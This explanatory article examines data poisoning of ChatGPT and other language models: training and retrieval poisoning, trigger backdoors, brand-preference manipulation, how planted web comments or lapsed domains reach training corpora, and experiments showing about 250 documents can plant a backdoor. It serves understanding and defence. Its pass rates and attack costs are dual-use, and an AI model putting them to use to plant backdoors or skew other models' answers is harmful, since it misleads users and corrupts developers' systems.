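# Data poisoning of ChatGPT and other large language models, and why search-manipulation incentives and secrecy make it hard to detect

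## How a chatbot's answers depend on web text, and the 2023 warning about ChatGPT

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in the data that an AI model learns from or reads, in order to change the model's answers. Researchers have studied it since at least 2012, at first in much smaller systems than today's. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, made the subject more important because they learn largely from text on the open web, and many chatbots also search the web while answering. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or put whatever they like on their own website.

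Some people already make a living by manipulating search results. In 2023 the writer Baldur Bjarnason warned that they had a strong incentive to manipulate ChatGPT too, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had done so. To judge that warning, readers need to know how outside text gets into a chatbot's answers.

### One question, three ways in

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, "which air purifier should I buy?"

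A chatbot's answers depend partly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses at the next word are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is likely to choose plausible words. OpenAI says the finished model keeps no copies of the sentences, but Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that models can reproduce some training text word for word.

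The model's answer to the purifier question depends on weights shaped by whatever reviews, forum threads and product pages were in its training data. If a brand's name often appeared near words like "quiet" and "worth the money", the model is more likely to write that name in answer to a question like this one. OpenAI lists public forums, blogs and posts among its sources, and filters out spam before training. There is too much text for anyone to read it all. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

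A pretrained model only continues text. Fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset, turns it into an assistant that answers a shopper's question. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a typical sequence in which people write good answers for the model to imitate. People also compare alternative answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. In NIST's diagram of this process, web text is plentiful but low in quality, while the human-written material is scarce but good.

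Outsiders can also contribute to later training, because some of the data comes from users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a page updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. By default, it excludes data from business customers and users of its programming interface. So a conversation about purifiers, along with anything the user pasted into it, may help train a later model. OpenAI does not explain on the page how it chooses among conversations.

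The remaining way for web text to reach a chatbot's answers is retrieval. Prices and product ranges keep changing after the date when training data stops. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, when a question would benefit from current information, ChatGPT rewrites it as one or more short search queries, sends these to search providers, looks at the results and may then send narrower queries. In the general technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages that match the question and puts them into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them, without any change to its weights.

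*Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 mini trained to answer shopping questions by reading trusted sites and combining what it finds into a buyer's guide. The tool looks up prices, reviews and specifications across the web, and OpenAI says it avoids "low-quality or spammy sites". Whether it recommends a purifier can therefore depend on what a handful of pages contain on the day someone asks.

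OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search, and a site owner can allow one and block the other. If a forum allows both, the same comment can influence answers through both routes. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat the comment as soon as a search provider has indexed it, and loses access to it when the forum deletes it. A model learns from the comment in training only if the comment survives data curation, the extraction, filtering and deduplication that turn crawled pages into a corpus. Deleting the comment after training does not change the model's weights.

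### What counts as poisoning

*Training poisoning* changes the model itself through its pretraining or fine-tuning data. A seller might post fake praise for its purifier across public forums so that a model later trained on those posts recommends the purifier without searching the web.

*Retrieval poisoning* works through the pages a chatbot reads while answering and leaves the model unchanged. The same seller might publish a fake laboratory test, which a chatbot repeats for as long as it keeps finding the page.

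NIST makes the same distinction under other names. It calls an attack data poisoning when the attacker controls some of the training data, and "indirect prompt injection" when the attacker alters pages that a model takes in at run time. The second term fits best when a page contains hidden commands to the model, which work because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A page of false claims with no commands can also mislead a chatbot, and the term "retrieval poisoning" covers both cases.

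A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the *trigger*. For example, a model with a backdoor could answer questions about purifiers sensibly but produce gibberish whenever a question included a certain serial number. Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and suggested that a publisher might put the trigger on its own pages to stop chatbots from using them.

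*Belief manipulation* needs no trigger. It shifts a model's general preference or factual claims, so that, say, everyone who asks about two purifier brands hears that the worse one is better. Zhang and colleagues tested for it with comparisons such as HP against Epson printers. They counted the attack as a success when

P("A is better than B") > P("B is better than A"),

where A is the brand that the planted text favoured and P is the probability the model gives to each reply. They used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, with 40 phrasings of each question in the poisoned data and 10 others held back for the test, so that a model could not succeed merely by repeating what it had seen. The criterion records which reply is likelier and ignores by how much, so a slight preference counts the same as a fixed conviction. For somebody with a product to sell, belief manipulation is the obvious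 form to want, since shoppers do not type secret phrases.

The remaining terms come from marketing. Search-engine optimisation (SEO) means adjusting web pages so that search engines find them and rank them higher, and much of it is legitimate. *Black-hat SEO* breaks a search engine's rules to raise a page's rank. For example, a purifier shop might buy a medical charity's lapsed web address to exploit the charity's reputation. Google's spam policies include a similar example. They also forbid showing search engines one page and visitors another, and buying links to improve a ranking. The policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-written responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that clarification to 15 May 2026 and adds that it introduced no new rules.

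*Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) is writing and placing content so that AI systems cite or repeat it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a chair retailer that pays a GEO firm to get its products into ChatGPT's answer when a user asks for the best office chair. They do not consider this harmful in itself. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) reserves GEO for cooperative, "white-hat" editing and contrasts it with injecting malicious content, whereas *SafeGEO* (2026) studies GEO as an attack by sellers through the pages they control. In practice GEO ranges from honest to deceptive, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone has been misled.

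### Bad answers that nobody planted

A chatbot can recommend a poor air purifier even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025 HouseFresh, a site that reviews air purifiers, tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on these products. *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies* reports that 43.1% of the facts cited in the summaries came from the product's manufacturer, with 19.4% from the manufacturer's own site and 23.7% from shop listings built on data it had supplied. The summaries also included favorable descriptions of models that HouseFresh had made up. When the testers asked for a good reason not to buy a given machine, the summaries did include criticism, but in many cases the AI had invented it.

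HouseFresh competes with those summaries for readers, so it has a stake in the result, and the test concerned Google's product, not ChatGPT. Still, it illustrates how much can go wrong without deliberate manipulation. Praising a machine that does not exist is an error. Relying on manufacturers' copy is a bias in the choice of sources, and it would persist even if every manufacturer told the truth. Sadeddine and colleagues likewise distinguish training data that is "naturally bad" from data that has been purposely poisoned. A corpus in which most purifier reviews come from American sites will favour brands sold in America, even if nobody intended it.

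Honest marketing is harder to separate from poisoning, because it is deliberate. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI invites merchants to send it their catalogues and promotions directly, and names Best Buy and The Home Depot among the retailers already doing so. A manufacturer that submits accurate noise figures is placing text where a chatbot will read it, and hopes to change the answer. If that were poisoning, all advertising would be too. Poisoning involves deception, either in the claims themselves or in who appears to be making them, as when a seller poses as twenty satisfied customers. The distinction is not perfectly clear. Wen and colleagues worry about unlabelled paid influence that reaches the user as neutral evidence, and every sentence of such text can be true.

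The same bad recommendation can thus come from an error, a lopsided corpus, a sales department or an attacker.

### Bjarnason's argument

Bjarnason published *The poisoning of ChatGPT* (2023) on softwarecrisis.dev. Shortly before, on 8 May, he had noted in a post of links, *Poisonings, Corporations, and other links*, that attackers could apparently poison models through instruction tuning as well, a form of fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers. That finding is the new element in the essay. His reasoning runs through six premises, though he does not number them:

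1. **A few planted entries are enough.** An attacker does not seem to need many, he writes, even against a large model. He cites research in which as few as a hundred entries in the fine-tuning data did the work. From there he guesses, with a question mark, that a few hundred web pages or even a few dozen might capture a keyword.
2. **Attackers can target particular keywords.** They might make a model always favourable or always hostile to a word, force it to mistranslate, or spoil whatever it writes on that subject. The planted entries need not contain the keyword.
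3. **Attackers need no inside knowledge.** Some published attacks worked on systems whose internals the attackers could not see, so OpenAI's secrecy gives it no protection.
4. **SEO operators have the motive.** They already mass-produce spam blogs to move a result up a few places, and Microsoft and Google were presenting chatbots as the future of search.
5. **Fine-tuning on user prompts undid the protection of the 2021 cut-off.** ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, and most people had assumed that text planted later could not reach it. But OpenAI had, until a couple of months before the essay, been fine-tuning its models on what users typed.
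6. **OpenAI does not say how it vets its data.** That goes for the prompts it trains on as much as for the original training set.

He concludes that, given the known attacks and the strong incentives, "it's entirely possible that bad actors have been poisoning ChatGPT for months." He then writes "We don't know" and gives OpenAI's silence as the reason. He identifies no planted text, attacker or altered answer, and neither shows nor claims to show that anyone had poisoned ChatGPT.

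In his essay, Bjarnason draws a comparison with the used-car market and tells buyers to price OpenAI's products as if they were defective and manipulated. This is advice about how to act without information, and it would be the same if no one had ever attempted an attack. He also repeats a researcher's claim that filtering out all such attacks is mathematically impossible.

The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the argument to a larger audience on 25 May 2023. Schneier's *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (2023) calls the original an "interesting essay" and quotes three paragraphs from it: the one containing "entirely possible", one saying that OpenAI would have to update its training data eventually, and one on filtering. The excerpt omits the studies behind the first three premises, and Schneier added no evidence of his own.

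Bjarnason's evidence for the warning is uneven. He links to a dozen papers on poisoning, whose titles cover regression, contrastive learning and federated learning as well as language. None of the titles mentions ChatGPT. He also conflates poisoning the training data with poisoning the pages a chatbot retrieves. The papers concern training, but his remark about capturing a keyword by getting a system to "index" some pages sounds more like search. This confusion mattered little in 2023. But if a chatbot reads current pages, a training cut-off does not protect it against retrieval poisoning, whatever happens to user prompts.

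Most of the premises are empirical, and people outside OpenAI can test many of them. Researchers can test the first three by training models on data with a known amount of planted text, varying the amount, the target and what the attacker knows, and measuring the effect on the models' answers. The results may not apply to ChatGPT, which is larger and uses filters and training stages that outsiders cannot copy exactly.

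The services that SEO and GEO firms sell and their clients buy are public evidence of the motive in premise 4. They don't show that an attack has taken place, and documented attempts would be stronger evidence.

Premise 5 combines several claims. Experiments can settle whether a small share of hostile user text can alter a model during fine-tuning. OpenAI's training on users' conversations is documented. The essay was premature in describing this practice in the past tense, since the company still trains on the conversations of individual users who have not opted out. Sadeddine and colleagues date the opt-out to April 2023, after Italy had banned ChatGPT over privacy. Only OpenAI's own records could show whether hostile prompts got through its selection in early 2023.

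Anyone can check premise 6 by reading what OpenAI publishes, and the result may change from year to year. OpenAI now describes its sources by category and mentions its spam filters, which is more information than Bjarnason had.

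## How planted text gets into training data

Bjarnason's first premise, that a few planted entries are enough, assumes that the entries reach the training data, as did most research until 2023. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) lists dozens of earlier papers that assume an attacker can alter the data and then examine the damage that would follow. Reaching the data is harder than it sounds, because developers discard most of what crawlers collect. A seller who has posted fake praise for an air purifier cannot see whether they kept any of it.

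### From web page to corpus

Few developers describe their data curation in enough detail for an outsider to trace a page through it. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open model Olmo 3 and its training corpus, Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a document count after almost every step.

The web text in Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that many other developers also use. A crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows their links to find more. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl fetched 2.10 billion pages in about two weeks, and 479 million of the addresses were new to the archive. Even a crawl this large covers only part of the web, so the crawler may never visit a planted page. For Olmo 3, the institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 such crawls, up to December 2024, though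 many were repeat captures of the same page.

The crawler stores each page as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay it out. Extraction software removes the code, menus and other clutter, and keeps the main text.

Rule-based filters come next. For Olmo 3, these drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents that are very short or very long, and documents full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language filter then drops everything not in English. Together with some rules about individual sentences, these steps cut the 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

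Deduplication removed three quarters of the rest. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, and finally cutting long passages that recurred across the corpus left 9.7 billion. Other developers use a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus where exact deduplication came before the spam blocklist and cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

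A quality classifier, a small model trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text, then scores each document. For Olmo 3, the good examples included conversations with chatbots and plain-language explanations. The institute sorted the documents by topic and score, favoured high-scoring ones in the final training mix, and ended with 3.15 billion web documents.

None of these steps checks whether a document is true, so a fluent review that praises a bad purifier is about as likely to end up in the training data as one that criticizes it.

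Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web text before training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes this as a response to usable real-world data running out. Some methods only polish the style, while others turn a page into questions and answers or lists of facts.

### Lapsed addresses and scheduled snapshots

Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that someone with little money could get material of their choice into a large dataset without guessing what a crawler would collect. They found two weaknesses in how people distribute datasets.

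Attackers can poison a dataset of web links by buying expired domains that it links to. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words, are lists of links to images, each with a caption. Users download the images from those links, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and a new owner can put different images at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in either dataset would have cost no more than $60 a year.

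Even this small share may be enough to poison a model. In a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced about 1,000 images for each of ten targets, then trained a model on the altered data. The model misclassified the chosen picture in six cases out of ten. New lists were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains, which anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

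The other weakness affects snapshots taken on a predictable schedule. Developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, as it does not allow crawlers to copy its live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the copying reaches an article before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The copying followed a fixed order and a public timetable, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article.

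Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to calculate that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves. They call the calculation conservative, but concede that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

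Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied what they had found. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each image's contents. If an image changes, its code no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool to check these codes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, though the paper records no change to the snapshots.

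Developers who keep only the pictures that match their hashes can lose more than half the data. Of the 2.9 million pictures from one older dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals, mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The paper's reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attacks work only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so expose no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points seem right, since the weaknesses were real but are ordinary and fixable.

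For chatbots, however, they cover only a small part of the risk. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a site's new owner can change what later crawls collect but not the copies already stored. Wikipedia is included in text corpora, but it and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3's pool, or 0.067%. Nearly all the rest come from ordinary websites.

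### Comments on other people's pages

In July 2026 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, turned to those ordinary websites. Many of them let strangers add text in a comment section. Someone who posts there does not need to own the site or know which pages a developer will use, but most of the comments will go to waste. The researchers' method, called HALFLIFE, estimates how many would not:

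P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. P(captured) is the chance that text added to such a page survives extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took archived copies of pages with comments, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the same extraction software the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters in turn. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the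 pages passed every filter.

The table applies these rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The product of the measured values is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.

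The filters appear to respond mainly to the page around the comment, so a short comment on a respectable travel blog would pass or fail along with the blog. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a gap Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. They also had GPT-4.1 reword planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed, but survival did not significantly improve. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference either.

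Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067%. The comparison is rough, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after curation. Curation discards most pages, so 0.13% of the crawl would make up a larger share of the finished corpus, and in that respect the comparison understates the danger.

But the estimate also assumes that an attacker comments on every page that has comments, which many sites would not allow. In a separate count of comment software, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429, about 23%, let people post without an account. If the same proportion holds for the pages behind the 3.4%, an attacker who used only those pages would bring the estimate down to about 0.03%. A determined spammer could create accounts without much trouble, so the true figure for such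 a person may lie between the two estimates.

Even if only a small share of planted text reaches the training data, that may be enough for someone who can automate the posting. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, which was enough to plant a backdoor in other researchers' experiments. A spam operation could post that many comments much more easily than a person working by hand.

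Graf and colleagues only simulated the attack, because posting planted comments on live sites could have harmed the people who use them. They worked with archived pages and tested the posting step only on private copies of common comment software. Their scan could not detect spam protection that runs on a site's server, so they say the 3.4% may be too high. Site owners can also keep a planted comment out of the archive by deleting it before the crawler visits.

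### What does not get through

Programmatic advertising, which uses automated auctions to fill advertising slots on other people's sites, turned out to be useless for planting text in training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. These advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

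Some other crawlers run scripts, so the researchers also opened 10,000 pages in a browser with scripts switched on. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame, which keeps its contents out of the surrounding page's text. A few slots did add words to the page, but these were Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray pieces of code, not text written by advertisers.

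Loading text by script has also kept articles from a real influence operation out of Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for Glassbridge, a network of sites through which Chinese public-relations firms spread state media under other names. Common Crawl held many of the pages, but they load their articles by script, and the copies that the auditors checked contained no article text. Press releases on Glassbridge domains did not depend on scripts, and Common Crawl archived them in readable form.

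Rewriting is a more selective barrier. Graf and colleagues took planted text that had passed every filter and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase it paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. What happened depended on how natural the text was:

- Strings of random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, survived in 1.2% of documents.
- Text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%.
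- In text meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content itself survived in 70%.
- Belief-manipulation claims survived in 65.3%.

Belief manipulation works through the meaning of a sentence, which a good paraphrase preserves. Rewriting therefore offers fair protection against backdoors with odd-looking triggers, but little against a false claim that one purifier is better than another. The test used one model and one style of instruction. Methods that reduce a page to a list of facts might drop more of the planted claims, or might state them more plainly.

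### Planted text in real archives

The best check on these estimates comes from text that people have actually planted for crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools built by opponents of AI companies' crawling. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated babble. Another, Poison Fountain, serves them fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. In the first six months of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from these two tools and a similar home-made trap.

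The researchers then searched FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. Two of the crawls behind it had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and one of those pages was in the corpus. When they ran archived maze pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed, so they would have expected about one of the 36 to get through. This is only one page, from a tool meant mainly to waste crawlers' time, but it confirms that deliberate nonsense can get from a website into a training corpus, and that offline tests like those Graf and colleagues ran can give realistic rates.

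Poison Fountain is a harder test for the filters because its output reads normally. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 samples by hand and found errors in 68%. They then ran its text through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The DCLM pipeline passed 0.1% of the text, the FineWeb pipeline passed 13.0%, and the pipeline for C4, an older corpus, passed 50.8%. Most of the rejections came from a rule requiring most words in a document to contain a letter, so the filters were reacting to the text's format and not its errors. Genuine technical documentation broke that rule even more often.

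The result was starker for program code, where a public filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output, compared with 95.0% of real code from the software-sharing site GitHub. This result applies only if someone first uploads the poisoned code to a public repository.

A page in Common Crawl's archive does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab counted about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, and expects them to skew future models. But in its audit, DFRLab could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. Meta may have filtered the pages out, but it may also have trained the model on them, since a model can learn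 from a text without being able to recite it.

### Other developers' pipelines

HALFLIFE's 0.13% is an estimate for one pipeline, and the Poison Fountain results suggest that it may carry over poorly to others. The same text was about 500 times as likely to pass C4's filters as DCLM's. Even a routine choice such as language filtering can matter a good deal. In the HALFLIFE test, the English filters removed about 60% of the pages that reached them, and a developer building a multilingual chatbot would not use them in that form.

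Recent pipelines also differ from Dolma 3's in ways that nobody has tested against planted text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that combines Common Crawl with third-party crawls, so a count based on Common Crawl alone would miss text from the other crawls. *ReScraper* (2026) proposes replacing the separate extraction and cleaning steps with a single small language model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports scoring documents for factual accuracy, which none of the filters in the HALFLIFE test attempted. That might catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but it seems less likely to catch a made-up customer's claim that a purifier is quiet.

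OpenAI and its main rivals may use stricter filters than any of these, or take less text from the open web. OpenAI says it filters out spam, but a HALFLIFE estimate requires the rates at which pages pass each step. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that companies that run commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store. Without that information, outsiders cannot calculate the chance that a planted comment reaches ChatGPT's training data.

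## How much planted text it takes to change a model in pretraining

Planted text that gets through data curation makes up a tiny part of what a model learns from. Until 2025, researchers usually asked what percentage of the training data an attacker would need to control. By that measure, poisoning seemed to get harder every year because corpora kept growing. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or several thousand novels' worth of text.

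In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of whether poison planted in pretraining survives the later training that produces a chatbot, and they chose to poison 0.1% of the pretraining data. They argued that an attacker could reach this level through Wikipedia alone, which made up 4.3% of their data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of the total. This argument no longer holds for the newer Dolma 3 dataset, where Wikipedia's share is so small that the same edits would affect only about 0.004% of documents.

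Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), then fine-tuned them on good answers and on people's choices between answers. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, three of their four attacks measurably changed the finished chatbots. One trigger made models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat the private text in their input, and in models above a billion parameters it leaked more than a hand-crafted attack did. Belief manipulation also persisted after fine-tuning. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make models answer harmful requests, failed. Safety training removed that behaviour, although the trigger still tended to garble the answers.

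The gibberish backdoor was also tested with smaller amounts of planted text. It still clearly worked at 0.001% of the training data, but not at 0.0001%. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment could not show whether the effect depended on the percentage of planted text or on the number of planted tokens, which was one million at 0.001%.

### The 250-document experiment

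In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the corpus and repeated every run with three random seeds, which produced 72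 models in total.

Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a raw pretrained model. They could not have measured a backdoor for harmful requests there, because a raw model will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. The model learns to refuse such requests only in safety training, so before then the trigger has no refusal to switch off.

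The test compared the perplexity of what each model wrote in response to 300 passages, with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable the words in a text are, so gibberish scores higher than fluent prose. Even an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 planted documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of their output by more than 200.

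The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model their share of the training data was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's data, but they worked no better and, if anything, worse. In charts that Anthropic published with its account of the study, the smallest model picked up the backdoor last and most weakly. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

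Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of planted documents, so 250 is not an exact threshold. In Anthropic's charts for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish starts after roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short of the number needed.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Larger models usually train on more data, which dilutes the planted text. They also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues point out could offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers changed the amount of data for a model of fixed size, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of planted documents. Another plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response to the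 trigger.

A model learns in gradient steps. At each step it processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights once, in the direction that would have made that batch more predictable. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of steps on batches that contain poison, however many clean batches come in between.

The hypothesis grew out of experiments with another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with planted examples mixed into the data. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. But when each batch contained more planted examples, the model needed more of them in total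 to learn the backdoor, as one would expect if the number of training steps matters as well as the number of examples.

In the extreme case, Souly and colleagues trained on batches that contained only poisoned examples. The model learned the backdoor in about four steps, or some 4,000 examples at 1,024 per batch. So neither the number of examples nor the number of steps needed to learn the backdoor is constant under all conditions. The researchers leave the hypothesis for further research, and add that a real attacker's documents would probably be too spread out for crowding to matter.

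Percentages do matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so halving the share of corrupted text would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and they spend most of their paper trying to explain why. Either way, the damage shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison. As corpora grew, an attacker would have to plant more text to make a chatbot worse at everything, but apparently not to create a simple backdoor.

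### Limits of the result

Producing gibberish is among the simplest behaviours to plant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

Souly and colleagues also did not put their 72 models through the later training that a commercial chatbot gets, but they did test how well the German-switching backdoor lasts. At least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining slowly weakened it, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the Pythia model on 2,000 questions in German with answers in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defence because the examples corrected the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who does not know about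 a backdoor can't target it that way.

The gibberish backdoor may be harder to remove. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it survived fine-tuning with a million planted tokens, a little more than twice the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The smallest amount Zhang and colleagues tried, 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect, and Souly and colleagues' 100 documents, with 168,000 tokens, also failed. So the two studies agree fairly well on how much text this backdoor takes. Neither tested whether 250 documents could affect a finished chatbot.

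The number 250 also may not apply to blog comments. Graf and colleagues used it as their target when they estimated how many pages an attacker would have to comment on. But their comments were only about 50 tokens long, and the documents in the 72-model experiment were more than thirty times as long. Nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would change a model.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, whose main difficulty has always been getting their text into a corpus. That seems right for attackers who control only a few pages. The finding is more useful to a spammer who can already post at scale, because it means that larger models don't take more planted text to change.

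### Brand preferences

The evidence is thinner for belief manipulation, the form of poisoning that would suit a seller of air purifiers.

In Zhang and colleagues' product and factual comparisons, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, even after fine-tuning. Their finished 7-billion-parameter model produced the false claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California. However, they tested belief manipulation only at 0.1% of the pretraining data, or 100 million tokens. That is about a million tokens for each of their 100 comparisons, if they divided them evenly.

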